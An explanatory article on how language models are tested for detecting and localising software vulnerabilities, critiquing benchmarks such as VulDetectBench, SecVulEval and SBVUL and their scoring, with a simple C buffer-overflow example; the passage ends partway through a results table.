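# Do Language Models Understand Software Vulnerabilities? Evidence from Detection and Localisation Tests

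## How detection and localisation are tested, and what a gap between them can show

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, such as leak private data or run the attacker's own code. Programmers have long looked for these flaws by reading code and running automatic checkers on it. Since about 2020, researchers have also tried using language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, including code, and can then answer questions about code. Some are small models that a research group trains only to find vulnerabilities, while others are the general models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

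The simplest way to test a model is to show it some code and ask whether the code contains a vulnerability. This is called detection. In localisation, the model must also name the file, function or line where the vulnerability lies. A model can correctly say that code is vulnerable and then point to a harmless line or describe a cause that isn't there. This gap may mean that the model never understood the flaw, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and count the answers.

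### One flaw, several questions

Much of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known vulnerability its own number. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports over 40,000 new entries for 2024. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts vulnerabilities into a hierarchy of types, from broad to narrow.

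Here is a short function in the language C with a common type of flaw, an out-of-bounds write:

```c
1  int read_name(const unsigned char *packet)
2  {
3      char name[32];
4      size_t len = packet[0];
5
6      memcpy(name, packet + 1, len);
7      return save_name(name, len);
8  }
```

The function handles a message from the network. The first byte of the message gives the length of a name, and the name itself follows. Line 3 sets aside 32 bytes of memory for the name, line 4 reads the length, and line 6 copies that many bytes. But a single byte can hold any number up to 255. If a sender puts 200 there, the program writes 168 bytes past the end of `name`, over whatever it keeps next to it in memory, and a skilled attacker may be able to take control of the program that way. The fix is a check on the length:

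```c
1  int read_name(const unsigned char *packet)
2  {
3      char name[32];
4      size_t len = packet[0];
5      if (len > sizeof(name))
6          return -1;
7      memcpy(name, packet + 1, len);
8      return save_name(name, len);
9  }
```

The two versions form a patched pair. An examiner can ask at least five questions about the first version, each with its own answer.

| Question | Correct answer for the first version |
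|---|---|
| Detection: is there a vulnerability? | Yes |
| Classification: of what type? | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
| Root cause: what makes it possible? | Nothing compares `len` with the size of `name` before the copy |
| Trigger point: where does it take effect? | Line 6, the `memcpy` call |
| Explanation: how does it come about? | The sender chooses `len`, no check limits it, and the copy runs past the 32 bytes of `name` |

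VulDetectBench, a benchmark from 2024, puts five questions of roughly this kind to models.

Even on eight lines of code, some of the table's answers are less clear-cut than they look, including the vulnerability type. GCVE's *CWE 787* reproduces the official definition of CWE-787, which covers any write past the end or before the beginning of a buffer (a stretch of memory for data, like `name`). The same entry places CWE-787 under the broader CWE-119, for memory-buffer errors in general, and labels it "resultant", meaning that it usually follows from another weakness. Here that other weakness is CWE-120, copying into a buffer without checking the size of the input. A strict marker will count CWE-119 or CWE-120 as wrong, even though a model that gives either answer has hardly misread the code.

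The root cause is harder to assign to a line, because it is a missing check. The patch adds the check in lines that don't exist in the vulnerable version, so whoever builds a test has to choose an existing line to stand for it. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, trace a missing check to the operation that should have had it, which in `read_name` would be line 6. Another test builder might choose line 4, where the untrusted number enters.

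In real programs the root cause and the trigger point can be much further apart. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) cites a study in which the patch and the trigger were in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities. Conventional tools that monitor a program's memory while it runs have a similar problem. According to MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2009), they report only the error condition, so someone still has to find the original mistake. A model that identifies the trigger point will therefore fail a localisation test if the answer key lists the root cause, even though the model has found a real part of the vulnerability.

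### Yes or no is still the usual question

Most studies test detection without localisation. Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025 and found that 156 test whether a model can answer yes or no when asked if code is vulnerable. Another 90 test whether it can identify which of several types a flaw belongs to, and 27 test whether it can detect one particular type (a study can do more than one of these). The review lists only 29 studies that add localisation. Kaniewski and colleagues point out that a yes/no answer gives no insight into the type or cause of a flaw, so it is of limited use to anyone who has to repair the code.

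Other surveys with different selection rules found a similar pattern. *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 studies of models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Of these, 40 work on whole functions, 13 on lines and 9 on statements. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found that 88% pose the problem as a yes/no question about a single function, rising to 95% among the papers from 2024.

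Part of the reason is that yes/no labels are easy to produce. Researchers usually search the public history of open-source projects for changes that fixed a security flaw, take every function the fix touched, and label the old version "vulnerable". This gives them thousands of examples without anyone having to read the code. Identifying the correct line, let alone the correct cause, takes an expert's time.

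### Three explanations for a right verdict and a wrong line

Someone who knows *why* `read_name` is unsafe knows that the sender controls `len` and that line 6 uses it unchecked, so they can also locate the flaw. If a model labels the function unsafe but can't locate the flaw, it presumably reached its verdict some other way. Researchers can therefore check for cross-task consistency, meaning whether a model's answers to different questions about the same flaw agree and are all correct.

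An experienced reviewer may suspect a file before finding anything wrong with it, and may be right to, since C code that copies data from the network has had more vulnerabilities than code that adds up a column of figures. A verdict that code is vulnerable can therefore rest on decent evidence that doesn't identify the faulty line. There are three main possible explanations when a model's detection and localisation answers don't match, and they predict different results.

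One explanation is that the model reacts to surface features, which are properties of the text that correlate with vulnerability without causing it, such as a function's length, the names in it, or a familiar call like `memcpy`. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, which discard the order of the words and with it any trace of how data moves through the program. It scored about as well as the leading specialised models on three popular datasets. This shows that surface features can be enough to score well on these datasets, but not that any given language model relies on them. If a model does, renaming variables or adding code that does nothing should change its verdict, even though the program behaves as before. The model should also still call the patched `read_name` vulnerable, because the `memcpy` is still there.

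Reliance on surface features produces a visible gap between detection and localisation only where the suspicious-looking line is not the faulty one. On the first version of `read_name`, a model that merely associates `memcpy` with danger will label the code vulnerable, will probably classify the flaw as CWE-787, and will point to line 6. All three answers are correct and consistent, so the test shows no gap.

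A different explanation is that the model identifies what the code does but lacks mechanistic knowledge, knowledge of how a flaw arises step by step from input through data flow and checks to the harmful effect. It might identify that `len` comes from outside and that a copy follows, but fail to work out that `len` can be 255 and the limit is 32. Such a model's answers should stay the same when identifiers are renamed. Its mistakes should be in the right region but on the wrong statement, and they should be most common on flaws with long or unusual chains of events. A hint about the mechanism should help it a lot.

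Some evidence is consistent with this. Xue and colleagues tested AI agents on the Linux kernel and found that the agents had less difficulty with flaws involving the bounds of a buffer than with flaws that depend on when memory is freed or how parallel processes interact. But bounds errors also tend to have more recognisable text around them, so reliance on surface features could explain the same result. An experiment by Wen and colleagues, described by Kaniewski and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It found that the models could reason about vulnerabilities but often lacked the specialist knowledge to apply that reasoning.

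The test itself may also produce the gap. A question may omit information needed to answer it, the answer key may be wrong, or the marking may reject good answers. `read_name` illustrates the first problem, because its code alone doesn't show whether the original or the patched version is safe. If every function that calls the original already discards messages whose first byte exceeds 32, there is no vulnerability. Conversely, the patched version is unsafe if a message contains fewer bytes than its stated length, because line 7 then reads past the end of `packet`, which is a different type of flaw.

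Whether a function is vulnerable normally depends on code outside it. Two security researchers on Risse and colleagues' team spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three widely used datasets against the original fixes. Depending on the dataset, only 39% to 65% of the functions contained the flaw. Many of the rest had changed only because a fix elsewhere required it, for example by adding a parameter to a call. The researchers judged that none of the 151 vulnerable functions could be identified as such from its own code alone. Usually the answer depended on what another function does or which arguments a caller can pass in. The sample is modest, and whether a function counts as vulnerable "on its own" is partly a matter of convention (a reviewer might fairly call `read_name` bad code whatever its callers do), but these limitations do not easily explain a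 result of zero out of 151.

The way answers are scored can matter just as much. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) had a small model write out the faulty line of a function. In about 91% of cases, its text did not exactly match any line in the source, even after they removed trivial formatting differences, so requiring an exact match would have given a localisation score of at most about 9%. When they instead took the source line closest to the model's text, it was the right line about 84% of the time.

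If flaws in the test cause the gap between detection and localisation, the gap should shrink when testers supply the surrounding code, correct the labels and accept equivalent answers. Human experts should also do poorly under the original conditions, as the two researchers did.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and two of them reinforce each other. If a function doesn't contain the information needed to determine its label, a model trained to predict that label has little to learn from except surface features.

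### Why two averages leave the matter open

Suppose a study reports that a model detects 80% of flaws and localises 30%. If the model detects every flaw it localises, then it detects half of the flaws without localising them. But the two figures don't show how many flaws it both detects and localises. With 100 flaws, they are compatible with either of the following tables, and with anything in between.

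| | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and localised | 30 | 10 |
| Detected, not localised | 50 | 70 |
| Localised, not detected | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 |

The overlap is at most 30, the smaller of the two figures, and at least 80 + 30 − 100 = 10, because there are only 100 flaws. So the share of flaws that the model detects but does not localise is between 50% and 70%.

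With the greatest possible overlap, the model also detects every flaw it localises, as one would expect if localisation only requires more of the knowledge used in detection. With the least overlap, it finds the right line in all 20 flaws it called safe, but in only 10 of the 80 it called vulnerable. Its two answers would then seem unrelated, and one would suspect a problem with the wording of the questions. Distinguishing these cases requires results for each flaw.

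Multiplying the averages is no way round this. Le and Huynh state the correct rule for a chain of questions:

P(detect, locate and explain) = P(detect) × P(locate, given detection) × P(explain, given both)

The second and third terms are conditional, covering only the flaws that the model has got right so far. A separate test of localisation on a fresh set of flaws doesn't measure them. A test of explanation that supplies the correct line doesn't either, because in practice the model would work from the line it had picked, right or wrong. Le and Huynh decline to give a single figure for the whole chain because they ran their experiments on different samples.

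Xue's group tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can search through a code base, on 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. They ran each of 37 sets of written instructions for security analysis with four underlying models, for a total of 14,800 runs. Their reporting is a good example because they marked every run on the function, the statement and the CWE type. The agent named the right function in 24.4% of runs, and both the function and the statement in 18.3%. It gave the right type in 15.7% and got all three right in 11.1%.

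Because these results come from the same runs, we can calculate how often the agent got one answer right and missed another. When it had the right function, it also had the right statement three times out of four. In 4.6% of all runs, it named the type correctly but missed the function or the statement, which is nearly a third of the runs with the correct type. Multiplying the 18.3% and the 15.7%, as if they were independent, would predict that about 3% of runs got everything right. The true figure is almost four times that, so right answers tend to occur in the same runs. Some of this clustering surely comes from pooling easy flaws with hard ones and strong models with weak ones, so it doesn't prove that the answers come from a shared understanding. The study also didn't include any sound code, so it can't show how often the agent would have raised a false alarm.

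### Guessing, and the model that always says yes

Raw scores on two tasks are not on the same scale. If half of the functions in a test are vulnerable, a coin gets 50% of the verdicts right. If the model must then pick one line out of twenty, blind guessing gets 5%. The usual correction sets guessing to zero and a perfect score to one:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that scores 65% on detection has a corrected score of (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.30. If the same model scores 45% on localisation, its corrected score is (0.45 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. Its raw score is 20 points lower on localisation than on detection, but its corrected score is higher.

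Correcting for chance helps prevent careless comparisons between detection and localisation scores, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. It aligns only chance and perfect performance, not the scores in between. The chance level is also debatable. Someone who knows no C but has heard that `memcpy` is risky will easily beat 5%, and when a model answers in free text, there is no obvious chance level to subtract.

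The correction also fails for a model that gives the same answer every time. On a test of 100 vulnerable functions, a model that always answers "vulnerable" scores 100% on detection. If it then localises 30% of the flaws, the study will show a gap of 70 percentage points, even though the detection score reflects no ability. Adding 100 sound functions to the test helps somewhat, because accuracy falls to 50%. But the model's F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged), is still 0.67, which looks respectable.

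A program that labels every function "secure" can score even higher. As Risse and colleagues note, it would be 95.5% accurate on BigVul, one of the most popular datasets, because 95.5% of the functions there have that label, but it would find no flaws.

A model can also give nearly the same verdict every time even though its scores partly separate vulnerable code from sound code. Le and Huynh chose a cut-off score for their detector and applied it unchanged to code from a later period. The detector gave a vulnerable function a higher score than a sound one about 78% of the time. Yet none of the vulnerable functions reached the cut-off, so the detector classified them all as not vulnerable. With chat models the cut-off is hidden, and the wording of the question may well shift it.

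Testing models on patched pairs, the same code before and after a vulnerability is fixed, is the best guard against constant answers. A model gets credit only if it calls the old version vulnerable *and* the new version safe, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero. In earlier work, Risse and Böhme found that the specialised models of the time were barely better than chance at telling the two versions apart.

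### Consistent and wrong

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating consistent answers as evidence of understanding, even if inconsistent ones count against it. The study covers general and medical knowledge, not code, but the same reasoning applies. Each model produced something to a given specification and then judged whether the result met it. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. Across ten leading models and 491 concepts, agreement between the producing and judging roles varied a great deal, even after correction for chance.

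A model can be self-consistent because it applies the same wrong idea twice. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more errors from a collection of physician-confirmed medical errors, even after allowing for how well each model did on medical exam questions.

The result holds between models but not within any one of them, so a model's consistency on a particular concept doesn't predict whether it will go wrong there. The comparison also covers only ten models, and much of the result depends on one test, which checks whether a model will endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning behind it. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. The same problem arises with a model that always answers "vulnerable".

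Vulnerability researchers can measure cross-task consistency by a stricter standard, which requires a model's answers to be correct as well as to agree. A model that calls the patched `read_name` vulnerable, names CWE-787 and points to line 7 fails this standard, even though its answers agree. But a model could still pass on the original version because it associates `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, or because it remembers a well-known flaw's CVE entry and fix from training.

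## VulDetectBench: five questions about the same code

*VulDetectBench* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that language models can detect vulnerabilities without understanding them. It tested 17 models on five tasks of increasing difficulty, using C and C++ code. The best models did well at identifying whether code was vulnerable and picking the type of flaw from a list, but every model did badly at locating the faulty code. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models rely on general features of the code without understanding how the flaws work.

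The models in the study, such as GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer benchmarks test whether the gap persists in 2026. The argument is still worth examining because readers can check how well the published scores and the test code's documentation support it.

### The five tasks

| Task | Items | What the model had to give | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | 1,000 | "Yes" or "no" | Accuracy and F1 score |
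| 2. CWE type | 500 | One of five options | One point for the exact type, half a point for a broader one |
| 3. Key objects and functions | 100 | The variables and function calls involved in the flaw | Share of the correct names that the model gave |
| 4. Root cause | 100 | The line that makes the flaw possible | Overlap with the lines in the answer key |
| 5. Trigger point | 100 | The line where the flaw takes effect | Overlap with the lines in the answer key |

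The last three tasks use the same 100 flaws, which also appear in the first two, so a reader can follow one flaw through all five questions. Liu and colleagues kept the code in each item under about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and included no more than one flaw per item.

The five options for the CWE question were the exact type, a broader category that includes it, two unrelated types and "No Vulnerabilities". The broader category also earned a full point under a second, more lenient scoring scheme.

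In a sample item for the root-cause task, one of the harder questions, the code checks that a string fits into 64 bytes, then copies it with `strncpy(buffer, source, sizeof(source))`. The last argument should limit the copy to the size of the destination, but it gives the size of the source, 1,024 bytes. Since `strncpy` fills unused space with zeros, it writes far past the end of a 64-byte buffer even when the string is short. The correct answer is the `strncpy` line, copied out as code. A model doesn't have to explain the error, so one that picked the line only because it contains `strncpy` would get full marks.

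### The scores

GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 were closed commercial models. The other 14 were open models, many small enough to run on one or two graphics cards. For the line tasks, Liu and colleagues computed two overlap scores, URS and ORS. Here are the scores for six of the 17 models, in per cent.

| Model | Existence (accuracy) | CWE type (strict) | Key objects | Root cause (URS / ORS) | Trigger point (URS / ORS) |
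|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.43 | 92.96 | 20.21 | 24.26 / 27.07 | 13.00 / 17.85 |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 85.01 | 72.50 | 27.87 | 11.77 / 27.99 | 22.43 / 10.38 |
| Gemini Pro | 73.10 | 70.10 | 13.03 | 14.64 / 23.51 | 7.56 / 18.89 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 81.82 | 77.80 | 30.26 | 17.49 / 11.46 | 6.17 / 2.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.40 | 62.30 | 22.83 | 0.19 / 1.10 | 0.17 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.45 | 26.00 | 9.18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

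ERNIE 4.0 was the most accurate on existence, at 85.01%. GPT-4 scored 71.43% on existence but 92.96% on the CWE type, which is odd if the second task is meant to be harder. It then scored about 24% on root causes and 13% on trigger points. These two figures measure the average overlap between the lines it gave and the answer key, not the share of flaws it located. Five of the 17 models scored below 50% on existence, and four scored zero on both root causes and trigger points.

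Scores differ widely between types of flaw, which the averages don't show. On root causes, GPT-4 scored 0.83 out of 1 for OS command injection, where a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command. It scored 0.00 for integer underflow, where a subtraction takes a number below the lowest value its type can hold. Command injection usually involves a recognisable call that runs a command, while an underflow can occur in any subtraction. The gap would fit a model that reacts to familiar names, but it would fit equally well a model that understands simple flaws and struggles with arithmetic. The 100 flaws are also spread across 38 types, so each of these scores is based on a handful of cases.

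### The same 100 flaws

GPT-4's scores of 93% and 24% come from different sets of code, since 400 of the 500 items in the CWE task don't appear in the root-cause task. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored five models on only the 100 flaws that the tasks share. In the CWE column, the figures in parentheses count only the flaws on which the model had also passed the earlier question about existence. In the last two columns, they count only the flaws on which it had passed the questions about both existence and type. The line scores here are ORS.

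| Model | Existence | CWE type | Root cause | Trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 76.5 (76.5) | 27.1 (22.6) | 17.9 (14.8) |
| Gemini Pro | 58.0 | 51.0 (35.0) | 23.4 (6.0) | 18.9 (6.0) |
| Qwen 14B | 60.0 | 57.5 (31.5) | 8.3 (2.9) | 4.8 (1.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 52.5 (52.5) | 0.5 (0.3) | 1.1 (1.1) |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 70.0 | 16.0 (10.5) | 9.2 (2.3) | 8.8 (1.5) |

The figures in parentheses appear to be shares of all 100 flaws, not of the flaws that the model had got right so far. If they were shares of the flaws it had got right, Qwen 14B would have named the type of only 31.5% of the flaws it had detected and about 97% of those it had called safe, which is hard to believe. As shares of all 100, the figures can only be equal to or lower than the plain scores, whatever the model understands, so they don't support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the models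 are even worse at analysing an individual flaw than the plain scores suggest.

Dividing by the number of flaws that passed gives a score closer to a conditional one. GPT-4 scores about 30% on root causes when it had the type right and about 19% when it had it wrong, though these figures are rough because the 76.5 includes some half points. Gemini Pro scores 17% on the flaws where it had passed both earlier questions and 27% on the rest. With so few flaws, neither difference means much. These results therefore show little sign that naming the type and finding the line draw on the same knowledge, whereas in the Linux kernel tests by Xue and colleagues, right answers clearly tended to occur together.

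### One conclusion, two claims

From these results, Liu and colleagues infer that models detect vulnerabilities mainly from "high-level language features" and "lack a deeper understanding of the specific mechanisms" behind the vulnerabilities. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might understand the mechanisms but still rely on high-level features when it only has to answer yes or no.

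Liu and colleagues didn't directly test the first claim. They didn't rename variables, add harmless code or compare vulnerable functions with their patched versions. They inferred reliance on such features from the poor localisation scores. At most, those scores support the second claim, and only if the high scores reflect real detection and the low ones reflect missing knowledge.

### What the high scores measure

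The right answer to the existence question is "yes" for all 100 shared flaws. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B both scored 100% on them, but so would a model that always answers "yes". The instructions may have encouraged "yes" answers, because they told the model to assume that it was an experienced vulnerability analyst and that the code might be vulnerable.

The full set of 1,000 items includes sound code, and Llama's results there are revealing. It got 694 items right and 306 wrong. Its F1 score was 0.7653, and F1 can be written as

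F1 = 2 × flaws detected ÷ (2 × flaws detected + wrong answers)

which gives about 499 flaws detected. The other 195 right answers must be sound items that it called safe. The same calculation for Qwen 14B gives 497 sound items called safe, so about half of the test must be sound code. Llama therefore raised a false alarm on roughly 305 of about 500 sound items, or 61%. Its perfect score on the shared flaws says very little about its ability to detect anything.

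The same check doesn't work for GPT-4. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it correctly answered "yes" on about 55% of its items, but only half of the other models' 1,000 items were vulnerable, so it can't have been scored on the same set. If it detected every flaw in its own set, as it did with the shared ones, its false-alarm rate was about 63%.

Even a model that separates vulnerable from sound items may not be detecting flaws. Liu and colleagues took sound code from two datasets, Devign and BigVul, but left out the code that those datasets label vulnerable because many of the labels are wrong. All the vulnerable code came instead from eight open-source projects and Juliet, a large collection of small artificial programs that demonstrate particular flaws. A model could therefore score well by telling Juliet's style from that of ordinary software.

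The CWE question has a similar weakness. Blind guessing earns 30% under the strict scheme, since one of the five options is worth a full point and another half a point. A model that knows the CWE catalogue can do much better without reading the code, because the exact type and its broader category may be the only related pair on the list. The code also sometimes contains the answer. Liu and colleagues say they removed obvious hints, but the code in the sample item defines a class whose name includes every word of the correct option, "External Control of System or Configuration Setting".

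All five models scored 10 to 22 percentage points lower at identifying the type of flaw on the shared flaws than on the full set of 500. The shared flaws come only from the open-source projects, so they lack Juliet's telltale names, and GPT-4's 76.5% on them is a better estimate of its ability to identify flaw types than its 92.96% on the full set. Correcting for chance lowers the 76.5% to about 66%. That is still more than twice GPT-4's root-cause score on the same code, so the multiple-choice format explains only part of the gap between the two scores.

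### Real programs with artificial flaws

Liu and colleagues classify the eight projects, which include OpenSSL, Wireshark and PostgreSQL, as "real" data and describe the items as repair patches. However, they state in their appendix that the comments marking the faulty lines begin with "STONESOUP". STONESOUP was a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to develop tools that protect software from its own vulnerabilities.

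IARPA's *STONESOUP Phase 3 Test Generation Report* (2014) explains how the flaws were made. The testers needed thousands of large programs, each with one known vulnerability, and couldn't write them by hand. They built software to insert flaws automatically into existing programs, so the flaws are not mistakes made by the programs' developers. The programs included the same versions of projects that Liu and colleagues used, such as OpenSSL 1.0.1e and Wireshark 1.10.2. NIST, the US standards agency, distributes the results and describes the wider collection in *IARPA STONESOUP Phase 3* as open-source software "in which vulnerabilities have been seeded". NIST's *OpenSSL 1.0.1e Test suite #4*, which Liu and colleagues cite, acknowledges the STONESOUP data.

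The insertion software added several pieces of code at a chosen point in each program. One piece read input from an outside source, such as a file or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program). Three more deliberately obscured what happened to that input, and a final piece contained the flaw. The software might put the flaw inside a function that calls itself, or hide the input in one element of a larger array. IARPA's *STONESOUP Phase 3 Test Case Creation User Guide* (2014) lists dozens of these complications.

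Some of the inserted code looks nothing like the code around it. Liu and colleagues ran Flawfinder, a simple tool that searches code for risky patterns, on one of the OpenSSL items. Its output shows a line that reads an environment variable called `UNAPPROACHABLY_MYRIAPODAN` into a variable called `humongous_phocomelous`. If the models saw the same names, they had an easy clue that something was wrong and roughly where it was. That may have raised their detection scores, and it makes their low localisation scores more surprising, unless the added complications cancelled out the advantage.

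The 100 flaws are also less varied than they appear. IARPA's testers wrote 98 flawed snippets in C and reused them across programs. Only seven of those snippets cover NULL pointer dereference, the most common type among the shared flaws. The scores may therefore reflect how models handle a few dozen snippets more than how they handle vulnerabilities in general. Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that their results closely mimic practical performance.

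Seeding does make the labels far more reliable than those Risse and colleagues checked, because the testers knew exactly where each flaw was. They also wrote harmful inputs that triggered each flaw and harmless ones that didn't.

The labels may still not match the questions. IARPA distinguishes a "crossover point", where the program enters an unintended state, from a trigger point, where the harm occurs. Judging by the comments they list, Liu and colleagues probably used the crossover point as the root cause. If so, their answer key marks a consequence of the original mistake. For `read_name` from the previous section, the answer would be line 6, so a model that blamed the unchecked length on line 4 would get no credit.

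### What the low scores measure

The exact localisation figures are uncertain because they conflict with the paper's formulas. As printed, URS is the number of correct lines divided by the number of lines in the model's answer, and ORS can never be higher than URS. But on the root-cause task, ORS is higher for 12 of the 13 models that scored above zero, including GPT-4, which scored 27.07 on ORS and 24.26 on URS. Swapping the two labels wouldn't fix this, because Mixtral 8x22B's ORS would then be higher than its URS.

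Other scores have similar problems. The lenient CWE score should never be lower than the strict one, but it is for four models, including ERNIE 4.0 and Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-4's score for key objects is 20.21 in the main results and 32.5 in the analysis of the shared flaws, although both should come from the same 100 items and measure. Localisation is still poor despite these discrepancies, since even the highest localisation scores are below 30%. But the scores are too inconsistent for fine comparisons between models, or between root causes and trigger points.

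Some of the failures also look like trouble with the answer format. Llama 3 70B did worse than the much smaller Llama 3 8B on all five tasks, and its strict CWE score of 26% is below blind guessing. A larger model of the same generation is unlikely to have learned less about code, so many of its answers probably didn't have the form that the marking required. Liu and colleagues found that explaining the terms "root cause" and "trigger point" made no difference to the models' answers, so confusion about those terms is a less likely cause.

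When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step, in a way modelled on how experts analyse code, its score for key objects and functions rose from 20.21% to 45.54%. This suggests that GPT-4 could identify more than its first answers showed. But the measure doesn't penalise long answers, so part of the gain may come from mentioning more variables. On trigger points, its ORS rose from 17.85% to 22.88%, while its URS fell from 13.00% to 1.64%. If URS does divide by the length of the answer, GPT-4 lost nearly all of that score because it wrote out its reasoning. Both scores fell on root causes.

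Liu and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B extra training on the two line tasks. Its score rose from about 1% to 39% on root causes and from about 0.5% to 52% on trigger points. The model could evidently learn to find the right lines, but if its training examples came from the same seeded projects, it may only have learned to recognise the snippets.

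## SecVulEval and SBVUL: naming the faulty statement and saying why

SecVulEval, a benchmark from May 2025, and SBVUL, a detection system from November 2026, give full credit only when a model names a faulty statement and correctly explains the flaw. The earlier line tasks in VulDetectBench required no explanation. The best model in SecVulEval did both for about 28% of the vulnerable functions. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) report 73%. Newer models probably account for much of the difference, but the two teams also used different methods and would sometimes mark the same answer differently.

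### SecVulEval

SecVulEval contains 25,440 C and C++ functions from 707 projects, covering 5,867 CVE entries from 1999 to 2024. For each vulnerable function, the answer key is the set of statements that the fix changed. The dataset also lists the outside code a reader would need to understand the function, such as type definitions, global variables and the other functions it calls. A language model compiled these lists. The SecVulEval team checked 100 samples by hand and found that about 83% of the listed context was correct.

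The team tested five models, each in a chain of steps. An ordinary program first parses the function. The model then summarises the code and lists up to eight warning signs. Next it requests definitions from outside the function, up to six at a time, in at most three rounds. It then gives a verdict and, if the verdict is "vulnerable", identifies the responsible statements with a reason for each. Finally, a separate copy of the model reviews the answer and can send it back for another try.

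The models therefore received only the context they requested, and they often requested the wrong things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it requested only 37% of the outside functions and 41% of the type definitions on SecVulEval's lists.

The team marked the answers by hand for 300 functions, 120 of them vulnerable. A true positive at statement level needed a correct explanation together with one of the following:

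- exactly the faulty statements;
- at least one of the faulty statements, if the developers had fixed the same flaw in several places in the function;
- the faulty statements and no more than two unrelated ones;
- the sink, which is SecVulEval's term for the trigger point, with or without the faulty statements.

The function-level test scored only the yes/no verdict. The F1 scores below are as published, in per cent. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

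| Model | Function-level F1 | Statement-level F1 | Vulnerable functions flagged | Flagged with right statement and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.89 | 23.83 | 90 of 119 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.25 | 22.38 | 87 of 119 | 31 |
| Codestral 22B | 46.61 | 15.31 | 55 of 120 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 35.20 | 13.57 | 44 of 126 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 45.71 | 7.14 | 56 of 121 | 7 |

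The totals should all be 120, and it isn't clear why they vary. The published recall has a bigger problem. Under the stated rule, a vulnerable function that the model flags for the wrong reason is a miss at statement level, but the published figures count these functions as false alarms. As a result, Claude's statement-level recall appears as 53%, although it found and explained the flaw in only 33 of 119 functions. The F1 score is the same either way because it weights misses and false alarms equally.

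The function-level scores don't show much ability to detect vulnerabilities, though they are much higher than the statement-level scores. A program that labels every function vulnerable would get an F1 score of 57% on this test, higher than any of the five models. Claude flagged 76% of the vulnerable functions and about 69% of the sound ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged 73% and about 70%. Much of the apparent gap between detecting a flaw and locating it therefore comes from models that flagged most functions as vulnerable.

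Some of the false alarms look like reactions to familiar code. In one case, GPT-4.1 reported a NULL pointer dereference on line 10 of a function that had already checked the pointer on line 6. In another, it reported a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory after releasing it, because the function freed some memory. But the function returned immediately afterwards, so no later use was possible. A model could make this mistake by reacting to the word `free`, or by applying a correct account of how a use-after-free arises without tracing what the program does next.

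### SBVUL

Pinzger and colleagues drew 200 patched pairs at random from PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities with comparatively reliable labels, and took no more than ten from any project. The vulnerable functions have a median length of 96 lines. SBVUL analyses each function in three steps:

1. A search agent reads the function and can open other files in the project. It looks at where the function's inputs come from and where its results go, then lists suspicious statements with a reason for each. Its instructions tell it to report the statement that actually performs the unsafe operation.
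2. A checking agent receives the list but not the search agent's conversation. For each statement it has to gather evidence, such as the size of a buffer or a check in a calling function. It then confirms the statement, rules it out or marks it uncertain.
3. If the checking agent has confirmed at least one statement, SBVUL labels the function vulnerable. Otherwise the label is "benign".

The answer key lists exploitable statements, meaning those that carry out the operation an attacker can use, such as an unchecked `memcpy`. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 drafted the key using the CVE description and the fix, neither of which the tested agents had. Two of the researchers then checked the key for every function and corrected it for six.

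A confirmed statement is a true positive only if it is in the key and a judge, Sonnet 5.5, accepts the explanation. Any other confirmed statement is a false positive, including every one in a patched function. A statement in the key with no correct confirmation is a miss. At function level, a "vulnerable" label counts as right for the right reason if the function has at least one true positive.

The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The words in brackets give the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The middle three columns give the number of functions out of 200.

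| Model | Vulnerable, flagged | Flagged with right statement and reason | Patched, flagged | Statement precision / recall | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (medium) | 83 | 52 | 46 | 0.291 / 0.242 | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 (high) | 167 | 113 | 121 | 0.212 / 0.466 | 29.5% |
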